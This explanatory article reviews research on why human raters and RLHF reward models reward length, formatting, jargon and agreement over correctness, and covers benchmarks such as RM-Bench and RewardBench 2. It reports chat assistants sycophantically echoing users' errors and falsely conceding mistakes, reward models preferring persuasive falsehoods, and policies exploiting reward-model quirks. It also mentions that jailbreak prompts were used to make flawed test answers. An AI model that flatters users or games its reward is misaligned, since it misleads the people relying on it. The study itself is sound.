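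Mistakes in the language itself may matter more. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared them directly with factual errors. GPT-4 wrote different kinds of answers to 40 general questions, including correct answers, answers with minor or major factual errors, and answers with the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. It wrote each kind in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The major errors were obvious, and one answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

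The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts", who qualified by holding a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings implies an expected win rate. The win rates below are calculated from the published ratings and count a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Experts |
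|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Grammar mistakes against major factual errors | 49% | 78% |
| Short correct answer against long answer with major factual errors | 42% | 69% |

The crowdworkers treated bad grammar and major factual errors as equally serious, and they leaned towards the long wrong answer over the short correct one. The experts had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the questions didn't require any, so the groups probably differed because the experts read more carefully. The expert figures are rough because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

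Much of the crowdworkers' error looks like noise. Their agreement with the experts was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement. Random errors largely cancel out over many pairs, but the preference for length doesn't.

Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved GPT-4's judgements of accuracy but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers' judgements. Hosking and colleagues' checklist brought quality scores closer to the errors people reported, but it can't help with errors that nobody finds.

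### When raters choose agreement over accuracy

Raters can also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for this kind of agreement. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When the user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error, even though they could identify the real author. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by up to 27%. When a user replied that an answer didn't seem right, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

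To see whether preference labels encourage this, the team took 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted the raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%.

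Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

However, the agreement feature covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which response better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and matching a preference is often just doing what the user asked. A vegetarian recipe for someone who doesn't eat meat would count. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers across the field struggle to separate sycophancy from related concepts and don't measure whether people perceive a response as sycophantic.

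Sharma and colleagues' next experiment avoids the ambiguity, because one response in each pair was false. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. A language model wrote a persuasive paragraph supporting each misconception and another refuting it. To make the supporting paragraph as convincing as possible, the team generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

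Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up. They tended to choose the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 usually gave the refutation the higher score, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time.

These raters were not the users who held the false belief, so their pride was not at stake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters produce less sycophantic rewards, and Sharma and colleagues expected them to be more reliable. The raters still sometimes chose the falsehood, presumably because it persuaded them or because they already believed it. Shared misconceptions may also explain the reward model's result. Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty by how likely Claude 2 was to call the misconception true, so on the hardest ones the reward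 model may have lacked the information needed to identify the better answer.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made the language model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated wrong attributions more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

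A tougher test sampled responses from a language model instructed to defend misconceptions. With 4,096 responses to choose from, the reward model still picked a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. An ideal selector, which picks a truthful response whenever one exists, would have picked a sycophantic one for about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. When the conversation included an explicit request for truthfulness, the same reward model favoured sycophantic responses less, so it could detect more sycophancy than its ordinary scores reflected.

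More recent models show a similar weakness. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from initial pretraining to release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training but present in every version after it. Post-training includes imitation of written examples as well as preference optimisation, so this result doesn't show that raters' preferences caused the change.

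### Recent studies of style and preference

Re-analyses of hh-rlhf find that presentation matters in combination with other features. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), educational content and clearly separated sections raised a response's predicted score the most. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that features such as length and signs of refusal had weak effects individually but influenced preferences in combination.

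Recent studies also suggest that presentation influences people's preferences. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared human and AI annotations of the same texts. Participants agreed with both about equally when judging sentence by sentence, but 43.9% preferred the AI annotations overall, while 23.4% preferred the human ones. The paper attributes this difference to style and structure. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific passages revised by a language model, mainly because they found them clearer and more exciting, but they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

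Human raters may have a weaker preference for formatting than the LLM judges that sometimes replace them. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each judged 30 pairs and chose the version with headings, bullet points and bold type 57% of the time. Four of five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often on the same pairs. With only 60 human verdicts, 57% is consistent with no preference.

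A polished explanation can also change what people believe. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales written by GPT-4o changed how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions. But none of these newer studies repeats Hosking and colleagues' comparison of the errors people find in confident and cautious text, and that comparison used models from 2023.

### Style as part of what people want

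A preference for good presentation can be reasonable. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his book on RLHF, Lambert argues that style is closely tied to information, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. He notes that the Llama 3 chat models did very well on Arena, where users vote between models' answers, and that people attributed this to the models' more succinct, clever and fun manner. He thinks RLHF would still be worth something if it only made models more fun to use.

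Lambert also concedes that developers often pushed "chattiness", his word for long and heavily formatted answers, much too far. He cites Alibaba's Qwen team, which found in 2023 that DPO improved human preference ratings but worsened benchmark results. He accepts that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly.

His argument accounts for several of the findings. Raters who punish refusals most heavily are punishing texts that give the user nothing. The correlation between assertiveness and quality is unsurprising if people want clear answers, and clearer scientific prose is a real improvement as long as the meaning stays the same. His argument also makes Sharma and colleagues' most striking result less persuasive. Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic paragraph to a bare correction 95% of the time, but the corrections were single sentences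 with no explanation, such as "That seems wrong to me."

When Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether texts contained factual errors, the crowdworkers reported fewer in assertive texts than in cautious ones, although the researchers themselves found more in the assertive texts. A liking for assertive writing doesn't explain this, because the crowdworkers were asked about errors, not about what they liked. The value of detail also doesn't justify choosing a long answer full of major errors over a short correct one. In Wu and Aji's study, experts given the same instructions as crowdworkers mostly chose the short answer.

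Hedging is partly a matter of style. An "I think" in front of a well-known fact is clutter, and raters who dislike it want better writing. But when the answer is probably wrong, the hedge is a sign that readers should check it, and removing it changes the answer's meaning. Raters who haven't checked the answer can't tell which kind of hedge it is.

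## Tests that hold content or style fixed: benchmarks of reward models

Raters' habits affect a tuned model only if the reward model learns them. Researchers can test for this with matched pairs of responses that differ in content or style but not both. They count how often the reward model scores the better response higher.

Early benchmarks rarely held content or style fixed. Liu and colleagues explain that, to keep costs down, designers often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Strong and weak models also write differently, so a reward model could score well by favouring the strong model's style, without detecting any errors.

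High scores on such benchmarks have not reliably predicted better results elsewhere. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, became the standard test, and leading reward models soon passed 90% on it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80%. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tuned a language model against each of several reward models and had the public vote on the results. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce less popular language models.

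### RM-Bench and its grid

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench, the benchmark with the Schrödinger's cat answers, to remove this shortcut. It has 1,327 items: 129 in open-ended chat, 228 in code, 529 in mathematics and 441 in safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then, under a jailbreak prompt, a version with factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, the team sampled several GPT-4o solutions to each problem, used known answers or automatic tests to check them, and kept one right and one wrong.

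Each response comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per item. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons where both answers have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three where the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and "hard" accuracy covers the three where the wrong answer is.

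The table gives results for three models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 and two from *AdaJudge*, a 2026 design that scores a response by combining several summaries of its text. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Tested | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
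| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini with AdaJudge | 2026 | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge | 2026 | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 50.5 |

The last column is easy accuracy minus hard accuracy. Every hard comparison has an easy counterpart with the two styles swapped. A reward model that follows content gets both right, while one that follows style picks the richer-looking answer both times and gets only the easy one right. The difference is therefore the share of cases in which the model picks the richer style both times, minus the share in which it picks the plainer style both times. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of 2024, at 70.1%, but in at least 42% of cases it chose the longer or more formatted answer regardless of which was correct.

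It did worst in mathematics and code, with hard accuracies of 28.4% and 30.7%. About seven times in ten, it scored a wrong solution in a richer style above a correct solution in a plainer one. Liu and colleagues warn that such a reward model may misguide a policy's training in these domains.

SOLAR, by contrast, did better when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, so on balance it favoured short, plain answers. A developer who assumed that every reward model favours long answers and subtracted a fixed penalty for length would make SOLAR worse.

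Some reward models score correctness and verbosity separately, which should help them avoid confusing the two. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for Nemotron. The correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

#### How clean the comparison is

RM-Bench does not hold content perfectly fixed. GPT-4o made the plain long version by removing the formatting, which should leave the content unchanged, but it made the short version by summarising. In chat, this cut correct answers from an average of 351 tokens (words or parts of words) to 40. Someone might reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake to a correct answer of one sentence, so part of the gap in hard accuracy reflects lost detail. This explanation is weaker in mathematics, where a wrong final answer makes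 the whole solution wrong. It also doesn't apply to normal accuracy, where the model with the best average score still missed a quarter of the errors.

For 284 of the 441 safety items, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer, so the two responses again come from different models. A reward model could also get these items right just by recognising a refusal. The Skywork model's 95.7% average on safety is therefore weak evidence that it can resist the influence of style.

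### Whether the hard gap has closed

Average scores on RM-Bench have risen a lot. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the generative reward models RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and J1-Llama-70B, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict, average 83.9% and 82.7%. The team's own Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, averages 82.6%. The team attributes its results to 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. It also reports that its best 8-billion-parameter model beats every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks it used, which would put that model above 83.9% on RM-Bench.

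The average is the mean of easy, normal and hard accuracy, so a model averaging 83.9% must get at least 51.7% of the hard comparisons right, even if it scores perfectly on the other two. That is better than the 2024 leader's 46.6%. But if the model scored, say, 95% on easy comparisons and 85% on normal ones, its hard accuracy would be about 72%, and its choice would still depend on style in at least 23% of cases. The best reward models have therefore improved, but their averages don't show that the gap between easy and hard accuracy has closed.

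Smaller reward models trained on modest amounts of data clearly still have a style bias. AdaJudge's models learned from about 40,500 human preference pairs, and their hard accuracy ranged from 21% to 44% across three base models and three ways of reading the text. On Phi-3.5-mini, the new design raised average accuracy from 58.0% to 59.8% compared with the usual method of reading only the last token, but it lowered hard accuracy from 34.7% to 21.1%. Choosing between the two by average accuracy would therefore have favored the model with the much stronger style bias.

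RM-Bench rankings have changed little since 2025, at least in published comparisons. In a table that Wang, He and colleagues released on 30 September 2026 in *Diffusion Reward Models*, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B still has the highest score, at 82.6%. Their own two models score 68.8% and 68.1%. They took many of the other figures from Liu, Zeng and colleagues' paper, so the table is a poor guide to what newer systems can do.

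### Which kinds of error reward models catch

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a better picture of performance by domain. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

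Three subsets test whether responses agree with the facts or the request. For "factuality", language models answered each question either normally or with instructions to include subtle errors. For "focus", a language model slightly altered the user's prompt, and the answers to the altered prompt became the rejected responses, which read well but do not answer the original prompt. "Precise instruction following" adds a constraint that a program can check, such as answering without the letter u.

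| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9% | 42.5% | 62.8% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (LLM judge) | 87.2% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% |

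The reward models nearly always detect when a fluent answer is off topic. Even the first Skywork model, which did so badly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, scores 96% on focus. The models are much worse at detecting when an on-topic answer breaks a specific instruction.

On factuality, the second Skywork model has about half the error rate of the first, but its score of 84.6% may understate how much the remaining errors matter. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer separately, and kept only the answers on which both judges agreed. Subtle errors are the most likely to make the judges disagree, or to be missed by both and labelled "accurate". The subset therefore probably contains too few of the fluent, hard-to-spot mistakes that would do most harm in training.

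The newest high scores come from giving an LLM judge better instructions. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a written guide for each domain, covering what to check and in what order. The judge's average rose from 68.3% to 86.8%, and its factuality score from 69.1% to 84.4%. The averages leave out one of RewardBench 2's six subsets, so they aren't comparable with its leaderboard. Yue and colleagues developed each guide on 100 cases from the benchmark domain it was for and tested it on other cases, but a guide can still reflect conventions peculiar to the benchmark.

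Asking a judge to spell out its standards does not by itself make it attend to content. In the same comparison, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it first wrote its own list of criteria for each question and then judged by it. The lists often left out what distinguished the answers or imposed rigid requirements. Because the model wrote the lists before seeing the answers, they could put too much weight on surface requirements.

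### Rewriting a response without changing its meaning

A complementary test changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the ranking should stay the same. *reWordBench* (2025) applies this test to RewardBench items, using changes that should preserve either the meaning or the ranking. All the top reward models it tested were brittle even under minor changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which ran the same benchmark on its own reward models, describes the drops in accuracy as large and sorts the edits into three families, one of which targets code, mathematics and safety.

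Some drops may not reflect a flaw in the reward model, since a paraphrase that loses a condition deserves a lower score. Another language model made some of the edits, including paraphrases, and *reWordBench* reports only small-scale manual checks that the meaning was preserved.

RewardBench 2 includes a "ties" subset of prompts that have many equally good answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, "red" and "green" deserve the same reward. Part of the subset's score depends on whether every correct answer beats every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 81.2%, and the best LLM judge in Malik and colleagues' table scores 90.6%. A wide spread among correct answers matters for training because, as the exponential formula implies, a policy will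 move towards whichever correct answer the reward model scores highest.

#### Evidence that preferences survive paraphrase

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report contrary results in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions from people whose individual needs were on record, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each, one that met those needs and one that deliberately avoided them. For meeting the person's needs, human annotators rated the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5. Both kinds scored well on factuality, although the second kind scored slightly lower (4.6 to 4.7, against 4.9 to 5.0).

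Ma and colleagues checked whether classifiers could tell the two kinds of response apart by style alone. One classifier used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of". Another used only features like response length, sentence length and punctuation. Neither got more than 65% right in any of the three subject areas. They also had a language model paraphrase every response, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. They conclude that the reward models were responding to meaning rather than superficial cues.

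This is fair evidence that small changes of vocabulary and syntax need not disrupt a reward model's scores. It doesn't conflict with RM-Bench, because Ma and colleagues kept the two responses similar in style, whereas RM-Bench's hard comparisons set style against content. Style can have little effect on a reward model's scores when two answers are similar in style and still sway them when one answer is ten times as long.

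The paraphrase test can't rule out a reliance on style, because the six reward models chose correctly only 60% to 68% of the time. The style classifiers did roughly as well, though the comparison isn't quite fair because only they were trained on this benchmark. Paraphrasing can also flip many individual preferences in both directions without changing overall accuracy. For some models, accuracy before paraphrasing differs from accuracy in the main results by about six points, which is more than paraphrasing changed it.

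The low starting scores may explain part of the disagreement with *reWordBench*, whose reward models started with high scores on RewardBench and so could drop much further.

### Checking a response against a source

These results don't settle whether a reward model can compare a summary with the article it summarises. RM-Bench's chat items and RewardBench 2's factuality subset test whether a response is factually correct, which a reward model can judge using facts it learned during pretraining. To judge whether a summary is faithful to its source, the model must read the source and find what the summary omits, adds or changes.

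A summary that correctly adds a politician's age missing from the article is factual but not faithful to the article. A reward model that checks only facts may even prefer the addition as more informative, so a good score on factuality is little evidence that the model can judge faithfulness.

ContextualJudgeBench (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) evaluates LLM judges in "contextual settings", where the verdict depends on material supplied with the question. Malik and colleagues mention RAG-RewardBench, which tests reward models for retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from documents it has looked up. General leaderboards such as RewardBench 2 don't separately score how well a model judges answers against supplied material, so a developer who wants faithful summaries can't choose a reward model by its overall rank.

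### Errors that ordinary models really make

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, avoids deliberately inserted mistakes, which may look different from natural ones. One part consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on pairs of answers from the voting site Chatbot Arena. The other part has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, a single language model wrote 32 responses, which a program marked right or wrong.

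On the second half, a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer response, chose the correct one 46% of the time overall and 31% on coding. So among answers by one model to the same coding problem, the longer one was usually wrong. The best reward model in the original study, Athene-RM-70B, scored 69% overall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has since reached 75.1%, so the improvement in 2025 extends to natural errors too.

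The human votes come from real users, so they are a good measure of popularity. But nobody verified the answers that people voted for, so the votes can't expose a mistake that the voters share with the reward model. The same applies to Frick and colleagues' final test, which uses human votes on the tuned models to decide which reward model was best. The negative correlation they found shows that RewardBench had become a bad predictor of what people would like, and people may like an answer for its style.

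### From benchmark scores to trained policies

A benchmark is most useful if it predicts what a reward model does in training. Liu and colleagues tested this with four reward models and the policies trained from them with PPO. RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks (p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-value is consistent with a sample of twelve points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task, so the result rests on very few training runs. They also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, a choice that could affect the result with so few points. In chat, reward models with higher hard accuracy produced policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting, but this result also comes from only four models.

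Malik and colleagues collected far more data, using each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected, and the factuality subset was the best single predictor. This is good evidence that benchmarks can identify a reward model suited to best-of-N sampling.

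RewardBench 2 scores were a much weaker predictor of results with PPO. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that high benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training results but doesn't guarantee them.

Personalized RewardBench contains a more extreme case. Ma and colleagues used PPO to train a small policy against each of six reward models, with no penalty for drifting from the original policy. A language model graded how well the policy's answers met each user's needs. Training against internlm2-20b, which was right on about 66% of benchmark pairs, lowered the grade from 0.14 to 0.08. The much smaller internlm2-1.8b was right on only 54% and raised the grade to 0.33. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy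 and the grade after PPO is 0.37, and six models are too few to distinguish that from chance, although Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor.

Benchmarks can miss reward model errors that matter in training, partly because benchmark responses come from language models writing normally, whereas a policy in training keeps changing its responses to raise the score. Suppose that one ordinary response in 100,000 contains an odd phrase to which the reward model wrongly gives five extra points. RM-Bench contains 7,962 responses, so there is roughly a 92% chance that none of them contains the phrase and the benchmark score is unaffected. The optimal policy would use the phrase in only about 0.15% of its responses at a tilt strength of 1, but in 99.98% at a tilt strength of 4.

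Frick and colleagues' benchmark gives a limited view of this, because it has 32 responses per prompt and a reward model can pick its highest scorer from larger and larger sets of them. On the coding problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the set grew. Wang, He and colleagues found that some reward models' performance leveled off or declined on the same benchmark. But 32 ordinary responses can only reveal errors that are already fairly common, and would almost never include the odd phrase.

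## Where surface preferences come from: training data and model internals

When a reward model favours long or polished answers, the bias may come from its raters' judgements or may have arisen during training. More careful raters would help in the first case but might not remove the bias in the second.

The length skew in raw preference data is often slight. In the data that Oprea and Bâra analysed, preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that RLHF turns a slight length skew into a large one. Tuning amplifies any gap in reward, so this could happen even if the reward model matched its raters' preferences exactly. To find out whether the reward model itself increases the skew, researchers need people and reward models to judge the same matched pairs.

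### People and reward models on the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

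GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote the answer to add the feature. Rewriting can change other things too, so instead of comparing the rewrite with the original, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the text again to remove the feature and compared the two rewrites. This method doesn't hold content perfectly fixed. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol.

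Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human verdict. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.

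The reward models favored length, jargon and vagueness more than people did, but not lists or flattery. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

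Overall, the reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but this figure is less informative than it looks. The paper measures agreement among raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three raters choosing at random would average 75%. The actual raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, which means the majority verdict on any single pair was close to random for these two features. The overall shares are more reliable because they average over about 90 pairs. Raters agreed much more on vagueness (85.7%), but they were the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

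### What the training data contained

Bharadwaj and colleagues next examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

On the matched pairs, people chose lists about as often as the reward models did, so the increase from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the reward models doesn't show that the models exaggerate people's preference. Ordinary responses differ in many ways at once, which dilutes the effect of a list, whereas in a matched pair the list is nearly the only difference.

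People rejected needless jargon about four times in five, yet the training data slightly favoured responses that contained jargon, perhaps because good answers to technical questions use technical terms. The reward models' 47.5% is much closer to the data than to people's verdicts on the matched pairs. The models seem to have learned the average association, which could arise even if every label were reasonable, without learning when jargon is unnecessary.

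Reward models' preference for longer responses is harder to trace to the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the correlation between length and the preferred response was about the same in the training data as in people's judgments of the matched pairs. People mostly rejected the longer version in those pairs, so the training labels are unlikely to be the source of the models' preference.

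Averaged over the five features, the correlation with preference on the matched pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the signs are opposite, so on average the reward models tended to favour the features while people tended to disfavour them.

This comparison comes closest to separating inherited from acquired error, but the crowdworkers who judged the matched pairs did not label the training data. The Skywork collection also combines several datasets, some of them synthetic. Part of the gap could therefore exist because the two sets of judges had different preferences.

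### Retraining on counterexamples

To test whether different data would change these preferences, the team picked training pairs in which neither response had a given feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected response, and the preference label stayed the same. The team then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon features. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

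| Feature | Change in how often the models chose the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

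Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the drops for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Disagreement may have risen for structure and sycophancy, which the reward models had not overvalued. The counterexamples always put the feature in the worse response, so they teach a general penalty but not when a list or a technical term is useful.

The experiment shows that a small amount of data can change these preferences substantially. It doesn't prove that the original data caused them, since fine-tuning can also suppress a preference that came from somewhere else.

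### How little biased data is enough

In an earlier experiment, reported in *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added the bias on purpose. They removed every UltraFeedback sample containing the format under study, either bold type or lists, then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on this mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in the format.

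With no biased pairs in the data, the reward model chose lists 51% of the time. When biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the rate rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% it reached 77.5%, and doubling that share added only two points. For bold type, a 0.7% share of biased pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

These conditions were ideal for learning a bias because the added pairs differed only in format and no other pair in the data contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, a response with a list usually differs in other ways too, so the same number of pairs would probably have a weaker effect.

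Zhang and colleagues also compared public reward models with their training data. In one collection of 700,000 pairs, exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of preferred responses and 15.9% of rejected ones. FsfairX, a reward model trained on that collection, was tested on 200 pairs that differed only in exclamation marks, and it scored the version with them higher just 28.5% of the time. This bias is in the same direction as the data but much stronger than the small difference there would suggest. People did not judge the 200 pairs, though, and they might also have disliked the exclamation marks.

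### Memorised exceptions and default rules

A reward model can match its raters on the training pairs and still apply cruder rules to new ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. Its memorisation score is

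$$P(\text{correct order}\mid\text{pair in training})-P(\text{correct order}\mid\text{pair held out})$$

A pair that gets 0.95 when included and 0.40 when held out therefore scores 0.55. The team held out all of a user's pairs together so the reward model couldn't learn that user's tastes from their other ratings.

They did this for two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries scored responses from 21 language models from 1 to 100. In Community Alignment, people picked the best of four responses written by a single model. The team labelled each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and fitted a small neural network to find which differences between the two responses being compared predicted memorisation.

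#### Why the reward models memorised easy pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues found that the best predictor of memorisation was a large gap between how much people liked the two responses. This is the opposite of what one would hope, which is that a reward model learns general rules for the clear cases and memorises only the subtle ones. The model did much better on these clear-cut pairs when they were in the training data, but hardly better than on other pairs when they were held out. They suggest that the training loss keeps falling as the model widens a score gap that already favours the preferred response, so clear-cut pairs offer a safe way to reduce it.

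In PRISM, this result partly follows from the training loss, which included the gap between the user's two scores. Community Alignment is better evidence because the same pattern appeared there without that gap in the loss. "Easy" refers to the strength of the human preference. The held-out results suggest that these pairs weren't easy for the reward model, perhaps because the reason for a strong preference isn't always visible in the text.

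#### Artefacts of how the data was collected

In PRISM, memorisation also depended heavily on which language models had written the responses. The reward models favoured the styles of particular language models, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a response from a less favoured one. People tended to like the same language models, so recognising their styles was a useful shortcut within PRISM, but it would be little help in judging a language model outside the dataset. When the same language model had written both responses, this shortcut was unavailable and the reward models performed worse.

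In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics, and concluded that the reward models were memorising a trait of that group.

#### Length and compliance as defaults

On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour responses that were longer, more complex and compliant with the request. They judged exceptions to these tendencies correctly mainly after seeing them in training. In PRISM, the heavily memorised pairs often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. The preferred response in heavily memorised pairs was also often a refusal. This would explain how a reward model can reproduce its raters' exceptions on familiar text but still tend to reward length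 on unseen text.

Sycophancy contributed little in either dataset. When only the preferred response adopted the user's framing without question, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs, so they apparently had no default preference for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly found that reward models chose flattery no more often than people did.

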